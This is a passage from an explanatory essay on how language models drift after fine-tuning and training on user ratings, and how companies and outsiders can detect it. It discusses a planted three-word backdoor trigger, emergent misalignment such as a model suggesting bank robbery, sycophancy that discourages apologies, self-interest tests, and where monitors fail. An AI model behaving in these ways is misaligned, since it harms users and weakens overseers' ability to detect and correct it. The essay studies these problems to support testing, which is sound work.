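| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The researchers suggest that the models partly forgot their safety training, or that training to be helpful works against refusing. Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data only reduced the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the original.

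A customer who checks for harmful compliance after fine-tuning can also miss it. Qi and colleagues trained one model to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with three nonsense words. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the words and 63.3% of those with them. Qi and colleagues planted this trigger as a deliberate attack, but Williams and colleagues' chatbots picked up a similar one from training on approval.

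In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can have much broader effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, notes that it did not occur after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

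In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and found that other kinds of bad training data have the same effect. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, which is closer to how companies train on ratings.

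Giordani argues that the training erodes the safety behaviour a model already has. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and found about as much emergent misalignment as in the safety-trained version, which is hard to explain by erosion alone. They propose that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters during pre-training, and that training on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones.

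Fine-tuning on a customer's data will not necessarily make a model misaligned. In the OpenAI experiments, mild misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Ordinary human-written data produced misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce misaligned answers to 0.1%. Rates also vary widely between models. One later study found misaligned answers 40% of the time in a model with 14 billion weights, while another found an average of 0.68% across nine open models, compared with 0.07% before fine-tuning.

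### Comparing a model with itself

A rise from 0.07% to 0.68% could be a real change or mostly noise, depending on how many questions the researchers asked and how much the answers vary. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats the test as a measuring device that needs checking before anyone relies on it, like a laboratory scale. The method has three main parts:

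- **A null test.** The same model answers every question twice. Any difference between the two sets of answers is noise.
- **Known doses.** Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%. A good test should find larger changes at higher doses.
- **A limit on what the test could have missed.** A result of "no change" comes with the largest change that could still be hiding.

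Kaplan applied this to two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, tested for self-interest, defined as seeking more resources, access or independence than the task requires. Thirty more tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests tested whether it refuses. Another model classified the answers.

In the null test, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. In 2 of 40 comparisons, the difference was large enough to look like a real change, which matches the 5% false alarm rate the test was designed to have.

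False alarms add up if a company tests often. A company that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor says it can, would make about 34 comparisons a week and get one or two false alarms from a single test even if nothing changed. Comparing each version only with the one before can also miss gradual change, since ten one-point drops could each go unnoticed and add up to ten points. Keeping an older version as a fixed reference helps.

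A test also has to cover the behaviour that changed. OpenAI's launch tests missed a change in sycophancy in April 2025 because none of them measured it. Separate tests are better than one overall score. In Kaplan's preliminary run, a harmful fine-tune's average score across seven kinds of behaviour did not clearly change, although its self-interest score was about 18 points worse.

### How many questions are enough?

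Suppose a chatbot refused 90% of harmful requests in spring, and a company wants to know if an autumn update has lowered that to 85%. The number of questions it needs depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. If each version answers n independent questions, with refusal rates p₁ and p₂, then:

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

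Kaplan uses a common rule that a test can reliably detect a change of 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of catching a real change (the test's power). Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to the five-point fall and solving for n gives:

n = 2.8² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The company therefore needs about 680 questions per test, and even then it would miss a fall of this size one time in five. With 100 questions, it could reliably detect only a fall of about 15 points. To detect a fall from 90% to 87.5%, it would need about 2,500 questions per test.

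The questions have to be independent. Asking one question in six wordings gives less information than asking six different questions, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. In Kaplan's data, this correlation made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large, which would raise the number of answers needed from 680 to about 2,000. Asking both versions the same questions can lower that number, because differences in difficulty between questions then partly cancel out.

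Detecting changes in very rare behaviour takes even larger tests. Kaplan calculates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Betley and colleagues' main test had eight questions, so asking each one hundreds of times gives a precise result for those eight but little evidence about other questions. A better classifier for judging the answers would not help much either, because in Kaplan's self-interest tests the classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers.

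### The change that reasoning hid

Kaplan's most important result concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3.5-9B can do this, and an operator can switch the reasoning off. The table compares each fine-tuned version with one trained only on correct medical advice. The first two result columns show the change, in percentage points, in the share of acceptable answers about self-interest. The last column shows how far a measure of power-seeking inside the model moved, as a fraction of its movement at the highest dose.

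| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged, and Kaplan could rule out a shift of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same version gave acceptable answers about 57% of the time, compared with 88% for the version trained on correct advice. The 3-point limit was accurate only with reasoning on, the setting Kaplan had tested.

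The model does not seem to have been hiding bad intentions. Its written reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers, and it gave an acceptable answer after unacceptable reasoning in less than 2% of cases. In a separate run, having the 75% version write 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) before answering removed about four-fifths of the change. Filling that space with rows of dots seemed to remove some of the change too, though this result is less certain.

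One possible reason is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so training on them mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the original safety training more chance to influence the answer. Kaplan suggests testing the first explanation by adding reasoning to the training examples.

It makes sense to test a model with reasoning both on and off, because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. OpenAI made this general kind of change when it cut GPT-5.2's thinking time. Kaplan's results don't show that the cut made GPT-5.2 less safe, but they are a good reason to repeat safety tests after such a change.

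Kaplan also checked whether harmful text in the context has the same effect as training. After one hundred exchanges containing bad medical advice, the original Qwen was no more self-interested and gave no harmful answers to new medical questions. It left 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of space. Reasoning was switched on in this test, so it could have hidden a change here too.

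These experiments deliberately fine-tuned two small models on one type of data at a time. Kaplan did not test closed models, companies' own updates or training on real users' feedback. The questions also looked like test questions, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but could not rule it out.

### Reading internal states

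Instead of asking questions and grading the answers, researchers can measure a model's activations. One common tool is the persona vector. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it is the difference between a model's average activations in two groups of examples. For sycophancy:

persona vector = average activations when sycophantic − average activations when not

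This is the same kind of calculation used to find the assistant axis, but for a single trait. To look for drift, researchers give the old and new versions of a model the same prompts and measure how far the average activations have moved in the vector's direction.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) combined seven such directions, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. They trained a program to predict from these measurements how often a model would give misaligned answers, then tested it on 468 snapshots of four open models taken during fine-tuning. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous snapshots (1.8%) and raised false alarms for 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor based on a single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7% of the dangerous snapshots and raised false alarms for 25.5% of the safe ones.

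Internal measurements can show a change before it appears in the model's answers. Wang and colleagues found that a feature they call the "toxic persona" became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which their behavioural test found no misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor gave less advance warning. Across 24 fine-tuning runs in which the model became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm before the model's behaviour crossed the danger threshold in four runs, at the same time in 16 and afterwards in four.

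The main weakness of these internal measurements is that harmless training also changes them. In Kaplan's experiment, training Qwen on correct medical advice moved its power-seeking measure about twice as far as the harmful advice added afterwards, yet did not make its answers more self-interested. An internal measurement therefore needs to be compared with the same measurement of a model trained on similar but harmless data.

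A monitor may also fail on a model it was not designed for. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitor unadjusted to a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous snapshot. After they recalibrated it on that model, it still missed 16.4%. The monitor was also unreliable when a model was misaligned before fine-tuning began, which could be a problem for a company that repeatedly retrains the same model.

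### Who can run which test?

| Method | Closed model, such as ChatGPT's | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions in the chat product | Any user, usually by hand | Any user of a product built on it |
| Asking questions through an API | Anyone with a developer account | Anyone who can run the model |
| Repeating the test on an earlier version | The company, and others while it stays available | Anyone who kept a copy |
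| Measuring activations | The company and anyone it lets in | Anyone who can run the model |
| Retraining without certain data | The company | Anyone who has the data and enough computing power |

Outsiders can check for some changes without access to a model's activations or its old versions. Kaplan found that Qwen's answers with reasoning off revealed much of what its activations revealed, so anyone who can turn a model's reasoning off can look for the same kind of hidden change. Outsiders can also save a model's answers and compare them with its later answers to the same questions, even if the company withdraws the old version.

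Companies can also monitor real conversations. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had flagged more of its content. Outside researchers could have noticed the change only by asking the right questions during those few days.

### Did users cause the change?

Neither asking a model questions nor measuring its activations can show whether users caused a change. Suppose a chatbot supports immigration in 20% of its answers in spring but only 10% in autumn, and its activations have changed too. The cause could be users giving a thumbs down to answers in favour of immigration, newer articles in the training data, a decision by the company or, if the testers used the chat product, a rewritten system prompt. The measurements could look much the same in all these cases.

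Kaplan's advice to companies that fine-tune a model suggests the kind of experiment that could also settle what caused OpenAI's April 2025 failure. The company trains the model twice, with the same settings and amount of data, but includes user feedback in only one run. If support for immigration falls only in that run, the feedback is the likely cause. The company should repeat both runs with different random starting points, because Kaplan found that two runs on identical data could differ noticeably in their internal measurements. Only the company can do this for a closed model, because no one else has both the weights and the feedback.

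## When should a model follow a user's values?

Even if a company could prove that its users had changed a model, it would still have to decide whether to undo the change. Users may give good ratings to both good and bad changes. For example, a model probably improves when it picks up their preference for short answers, but probably gets worse when it picks up a habit of telling people they were right to shout at their sister.

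### What following a user can mean

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could follow. Suppose the man who is trying to stay sober tells an agent to order him a bottle of whisky.

| What the agent follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what he says | Order the bottle |
| Intentions: what he means | Order the brand and size he has in mind |
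| Revealed preferences: what his behaviour suggests he wants | Order it, and offer another next Friday because he has bought whisky on Fridays before |
| Informed preferences: what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts | Remind him of what happened last time |
| Interests: what is good for him | Decline, and suggest calling a friend |
| Values: what he or his society thinks he ought to do | Mention the promise he made to his daughter |

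Ratings are closest to revealed preferences, the third row, because giving a thumbs up is behaviour. Gabriel gives three reasons not to rely on revealed preferences alone. People want things that harm them, as in addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of which are malicious. And people who have had few opportunities may ask for little because they have stopped expecting more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

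The later rows solve some of these problems but create others. The philosopher David Hume held that a rational, well-informed person can still want anything, even to harm himself, so informed preferences don't rule out the whisky. The person's interests do rule it out, but an act such as theft can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Following values would rule out such acts, but someone has to decide whose values count.

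It's also hard to say what a value is. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition as too vague to use and instead defines values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not just means to something else. Sobriety may not be one of the man's values by this test, since he may want it only so that he can be a reliable father. An agent that knew this could help him in other ways besides refusing to buy whisky.

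Gabriel prefers that models follow moral principles that combine several of the targets. One example is John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Under this principle, the man is free to drink the whisky unless he is about to drive.

### The case for following users

An adult who knows the risks of drinking is entitled to buy whisky, and an agent that refuses to buy it for him takes that decision away from him. Many other decisions have no expert answer. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, gives the example of choosing between careers in philosophy, law and botany. Each is worthwhile in its own way, and the person has to decide which matters most. General advice about the examined life or serving justice doesn't help much, but an adviser that knows the person can remind them what they have cared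 about before.

A model that ignores its user's values still follows someone else's. For example, xAI stopped Grok from mirroring other people's posts and instead steered it in a direction the company chose. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026. A few employees can therefore set the default answer to a moral question for more people than live in any country except India and China.

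In *Guardian Angels* (2025), the writer Gwern argues that chatbots serve their owners, who have reasons to sell advertising and subscriptions and eventually to replace the user's labour. Post-training also averages people's preferences as if everyone shared the same ones. Gwern cites a test in which human judges of simple summaries disagreed up to 35% of the time, and the researchers took this as support for using a model as the judge.

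Gwern would instead train a separate model for each person on that person's emails, chats and answers to questions, so that it shares their values. Under a principle called mental sovereignty, any guidance the model gives its user must derive from that user. Gwern calls such a model a guardian angel. Unlike the flattering ChatGPT of April 2025, it would ask its user hard questions instead of guessing their values from ratings, try not to take up more of their time than necessary, and help them develop their ideals.

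The proposal has two large gaps. Gwern writes that the user's ethics are not the developer's problem, so a guardian angel trained on a fraudster would presumably help with fraud. A guardian angel would also cost more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, so for some time it would mainly protect the mental sovereignty of the well-off. In a comment on *Guardian Angels*, a reader on the forum LessWrong also doubted that a model becomes trustworthy by sharing its user's values.

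The worry about companies still applies to the obvious compromise of following what users would want on reflection. Nobody can observe that directly, so a company can pass off its own preferences as the user's better judgment. Asking people later is less open to abuse. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note, describes hypothetical systems that recommend content people endorse in the long term instead of whatever holds their attention. A chatbot company could similarly ask some users a week later whether they are still glad of an answer. It could then take account of regrets like the man's about the drink.

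### What agreement does to people who want advice

The most direct evidence for limits on following users' values comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

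Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, described in their 2025 preprint. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had blamed them, and read one reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The table compares the people who got agreement with those who got criticism.

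| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they thought they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −28% | −21% | −10% |

For the real conflicts, these differences are about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Of the participants who received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who received agreement.

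People nevertheless rated the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In two of the experiments, they also rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher when it was agreeable. A company that trained its model on these ratings would teach it to discourage apologies.

It's less clear that an agreeable chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable version with a critical one, without a neutral version or a group that used no AI, so part of the difference may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. They also didn't establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became surer that they were right may have been right.

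Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without AI, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others first talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one told to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone (about a fifth of the typical spread in people's choices). Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that users would move apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less but didn't drive them apart, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable.

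Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn something from the chatbot's arguments and discount the flattery they expect. That seems plausible for investments, where there are facts to learn. A person who has just fallen out with a friend may want something other than facts.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. People who chose the agreeable one were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

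In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal matters with an agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people and were no less humble about their own opinions.

Someone can reasonably want comfort after an argument, and a model that offers it may be following a preference they would stand by. This becomes a problem when the person mistakes the comfort for an impartial judgment of who was right. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the agreeable chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

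### When the model changes what its user wants

The discussion so far has treated the user's preferences as fixed, and a model could either follow or resist them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when those preferences change, partly because of the AI.

In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant meant to do what Alice wants could then justify either refusing the order or placing it.

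The problem gets worse if training rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction. Calming her worries about her health might then score better than encouraging her to eat well every day. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

Ordinary training assumes a single reward function, a rule that scores everything the model does. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, which they write as θ (theta), and let the model's actions change θ. In simplified form, the total score is:

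total = R_θ(first action) + R_θ(second action) + R_θ(third action) + ...

The difficulty is which θ to use for each action. Their example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now scores this at −100. If the system does it once, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores it at +100. Count doing nothing as 0, and suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row:

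- Judged by Bob's view at each moment, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so the system should convert him.
- Judged by the original Bob throughout, it is −300, so the system should leave him alone.
- Judged by the converted Bob throughout, it is +300.

We can't tell from the arithmetic which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could fit a change we would welcome, such as someone learning to love a subject he used to hate. They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts and find a flaw in each.

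| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The model gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The model may change the person in any way that produces a good final verdict |
| The person's at the start | The model holds the person to views they might outgrow |
| The person's as it would have developed without the model | The model can't help the person to do better than that |
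| The person's at each moment, but the model must not affect how they develop | There may be almost nothing the model can do |
| The person's at the next moment only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the model | The versions may agree on nothing but inaction |

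Standard training on human preferences most resembles the second rule, because people judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that persuades them of its own merits gets a good rating. Retraining often may not help, because if the model has already changed a person's values, their ratings will reflect that change.

These are toy examples, so they can't show how often real chatbots change what people want. But they do show that a company can't justify its product just by saying that it gives users what they ask for, because the product may have helped to shape those requests.

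Lang calls the choice between a user's original and present values the Anchoring Problem. An agent can "drop anchor" and hold people to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever they believe now. Lang recommends that the agent reason with the user instead. When the man asks for whisky, the agent might remind him that last month he asked for help staying sober, and ask whether he has changed his mind or is having a bad evening.

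Asking the man respects his right to decide while still taking last month's request into account. It doesn't always work, because a man who badly wants a drink can say that he has changed his mind. Lang also admits that the adviser would need to be a competent partner in every area of philosophy, which is a high standard for software that orders groceries. But answering the question takes the man only a few seconds, and he can still overrule the software.

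### People who gave no rating

Following a user's values can harm people who aren't in the conversation, such as the friend who never received an apology, the teacher whose student wants homework that hides its use of AI, and anyone a user plans to cheat. Collecting more ratings from users can't correct for this, because the people harmed are not among the raters. The argument from autonomy doesn't justify following the user in these cases either, because it supports a person's right to run their own life, and apologies, homework and fraud all affect other people.

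Retraining also affects other users. Suppose 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 users think that a 25-year-old should marry whoever she likes, and 100 come from families where her parents' consent matters a great deal. If the company trains one default answer on everyone's approval, the 100 will keep getting advice that doesn't fit their lives, though being outnumbered doesn't make them wrong about how a family should live. Training can also amplify the majority view in the training data, as Liu and colleagues found with their models.

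In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. It can present the whole range of reasonable answers, let each user steer it toward a particular outlook, or give each answer as often as the population does. In the marriage example, the third method would give a user from the minority the majority's answer nine times out of ten. The first method is fairer, but it may not help someone much if she has to call her mother tonight.

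Steering suits this question best, provided the woman says what matters in her family and the model doesn't guess it from her surname. It would be a bad way to answer a question about whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy, because the answer doesn't depend on her values.

### Do users agree to teach the model?

A person who clicks thumbs up on a comforting answer probably thinks of it as a thank-you, or as a way to tell the company that the product works. The click may also have a small influence on what the model tells other people. It would count as consent to that use only if the person knew about it and could refuse.

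ChatGPT's users can only partly opt out of sharing their conversations, because if they rate a response, the whole conversation can still be shared. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (September 2026) reported that contractors on a programme called Project Lily were reading real conversations. The contractors did not see usernames, but summaries from ChatGPT's memory could give them more context about the user. Opting out covers only new chats, so people who first learned about the contractors from the news could not protect the chats they had already written.

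Having people read chats is also one of the better safeguards against a model that has learned to please users. Meta's researchers discovered their chatbot's compulsive goodbyes this way. A company that promised never to let anyone read a chat would have to rely more on user ratings, such as thumbs-ups and hearts. It could instead pay a smaller group of users who explicitly agree to have their chats read, although they may differ from users who don't agree.

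Users would also have to consent to the model's influence on them, but many don't see it. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research from the same year that found people are unlikely to notice sycophancy.

Warning users that a chatbot may be sycophantic doesn't seem to stop it from influencing them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with a chatbot. A label saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A stronger label, warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, made people trust it less and think it less objective, but didn't reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make up with the other person. A company therefore can't add a warning and treat whatever users then decide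 as their free choice.

### What developers let users change

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an early paper on models that learn from individual feedback, proposes three tiers of rules for them. The law sets outer limits for everyone, the company may add its own, and users can adapt the model within both sets of limits.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published similar rules that reserve some decisions for the company. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's most basic rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. Users can change defaults such as tone and length, but not the basic rules. On mirroring, it says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the model shouldn't change its position just to agree.

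Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, has a short list of absolute prohibitions and leaves more to the model's judgment. Users can ask for harsh criticism or bad language. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal problems, unless there are signs of danger. The constitution treats relying on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse doing so on reflection.

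In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI's rules are closer to following instructions within limits, while Anthropic's give more weight to informed preferences and interests. Anthropic's approach would better serve the man who wants whisky on a bad evening, but it also requires more trust in the company's idea of what he would want on reflection. Neither company's document guarantees how a model behaves, as OpenAI's April 2025 update showed.

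### A parent asks about a sick child

Suppose a mother has told a chatbot several times that she distrusts vaccines, and the product has stored this. Later she writes, without mentioning vaccines, that her four-year-old has a high fever and a rash, and asks what to do.

An unvaccinated child with a fever and a rash may have measles, so a careful model has to ask whether the child has had the measles vaccine. A model that optimized for her approval would reassure her and avoid the subject. The stored note doesn't show whether the child is vaccinated, because many parents have doubts and vaccinate anyway. A model that assumed she hadn't vaccinated would be stereotyping her, as the models in Fu and colleagues' experiment did with political labels.

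Most of the apparent conflict between respecting her values and protecting the child disappears once we separate her values from her beliefs. She wants her child to be well, and a good adviser would want that too. Her belief that vaccines are dangerous is a factual claim, and she would presumably want to know if it was wrong. She may also believe that parents, not governments, should make medical decisions for children. That is a moral and political view, and the model has no reason to argue with it during a midnight conversation.

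This is a hard case for Gwern's proposal. Gwern counts a person's goals, beliefs and ideologies as part of who they are. A model that copied all of these would share the mother's mistake when she most needed someone who didn't. It would serve her better if it took on her goals and checked her beliefs.

The argument from autonomy is also weaker here than in the whisky example, because the child will bear the consequences and didn't choose them. Measles spreads easily and could harm other children, so the model should suggest calling ahead before taking the child into a crowded waiting room.

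Even so, the model shouldn't lecture the mother, because she may close the chat and miss the rest of the advice, including which symptoms mean she should go to a hospital at once. It also shouldn't use her fear to change her mind about vaccines without saying so. Even if she later agreed, it would have influenced her in a way she hadn't asked for and couldn't see. The model can ask about vaccination as a nurse would, explain in a sentence why the answer matters, and discuss vaccines further if she wants to.

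The model can reasonably use her stored note to decide how to word the question, but the note shouldn't affect whether it asks. For example, the model might tell her that it isn't asking to judge her.

Training on ratings could undo this. If parents who distrust vaccines regularly gave the question a thumbs down, and the model could recognise them from their stored notes, it might learn to ask everyone except them. Williams and colleagues' chatbot similarly learned to treat vulnerable users differently. The average rating would rise, but the model would no longer ask the parents whose children were most likely to have measles.

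## Who is responsible for a model that changes after release, and what can they still control?

Suppose a chatbot learned to stop asking parents who distrust vaccines about the measles vaccine, and a child became seriously ill as a result. No engineer wrote that rule, and the parents who clicked thumbs down because they disliked the question didn't know they were changing the advice other families would get. The company may have learned of the change only when someone complained.

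### Matthias's argument

In an influential paper, *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that it may be unjust to blame anyone in a case like this. The argument begins with ordinary machines. If someone uses a candle normally and burns down the house, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. In both cases responsibility follows control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

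A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it was installed. Such mistakes are unavoidable, since the elevator learns by trial and error. As the maker's influence over the machine shrinks, the influence of its users and surroundings grows, and there are too many of them to predict. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

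Unlike the elevator, today's mainstream chatbots keep the same weights between releases, so a company that retrains one in batches can test each version before anyone uses it. The argument also fits an agent's notes poorly. Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose knowledge people can only infer from how the networks behave, with older programs that stored facts and rules in a form people could read and correct. A neural network writes the agent's notes, but the agent's owner can read them as easily as people could read the facts and rules in those older programs.

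### What a company can foresee

Matthias's conclusion is about specific acts. In a footnote, he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators at all if the manual doesn't disclose their dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is the main one for a chatbot trained on ratings. Meta's researchers probably didn't expect their chatbot to say goodbye over and over, but they had reason to expect that a model trained to get hearts would get them in some unwelcome way.

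OpenAI was in a similar position when it added the ratings signal in April 2025. Research had already found that human judges tend to favour agreement, and the company went ahead despite some testers' doubts.

Matthias would answer that knowing the odds is not enough. Even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, a particular elevator might not. This is true, but people are often responsible for risks without knowing how the harm will come about, just as a drunk driver is responsible without knowing whom he will hit.

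Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reach the same conclusion about cars in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a manager who puts a vehicle on public roads, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, is culpable for what follows. They consider it more controversial to blame the developers, who have less power over such decisions. By this reasoning, the executive who approves a model's launch bears more of the blame than the engineer who built the reward signal.

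They also argue that Matthias describes only one of four gaps. The last column applies their categories to the measles case.

| Kind of responsibility | What it means | How a gap could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | Each team did its own part reasonably well, so each has an excuse |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | Nobody at the company can explain why the chatbot stopped asking |
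| Public accountability | Public bodies explaining their actions to citizens | A health service offers the chatbot to patients and can't account for its advice |
| Active responsibility | Acting in advance to prevent harm | Nobody thought it was their job to check how the chatbot treats different groups of parents |

The excuse in the first row is much older than AI. Political theorists call it the problem of many hands, and it can arise in any large bureaucracy. One team designs the reward, another runs the tests, and a third sees that users like the result.

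Some philosophers accept that no one will be to blame for a few harms. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have agreed standards of care for bridges, but people disagree about the standards for AI. That disagreement has narrowed for chatbots since 2025, because companies now have sycophancy tests and know that an average score can hide harm to a small group. A company that skips such checks has a weaker excuse than it would have had a few years ago.

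Others deny that there is a gap. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new technological entities. People already correct, restrict and withdraw chatbots. These responses may prevent further harm, but a chatbot cannot compensate the family or justify the decision to train it on ratings, so it is still mostly people who must answer for the harm.

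In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the problem is too many people being responsible. He holds that someone must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but he would wrong the parents if he dismissed it as an accident that had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Several people at a chatbot company could owe the same to a sick child's family.

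Kiener can be right about this without refuting Matthias, because owing someone an answer is different from deserving blame. His two conditions are still useful for deciding who has to answer. The parents who gave a thumbs down helped cause the harm, but it is hard to see what duty they had to guard against it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention the similar case of pollution, where it makes little sense to hold each person legally liable for a tiny share, though others may still blame or shame them. Raters have a better excuse than polluters, since few of them know that a click can change what the model tells strangers. Someone who rates answers to plant a falsehood doesn't have that excuse.

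If a company chose to train on ratings, little of the gap in responsibility remains for the company as a whole, though it is harder to say which of its employees deserve blame. A gap remains for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect, but fewer harms qualify each time researchers or companies publish a failure. For example, a developer could fairly have been surprised to see one model pass its political leaning to another through answers to school mathematics problems, until someone showed that this can happen.

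### Meaningful human control

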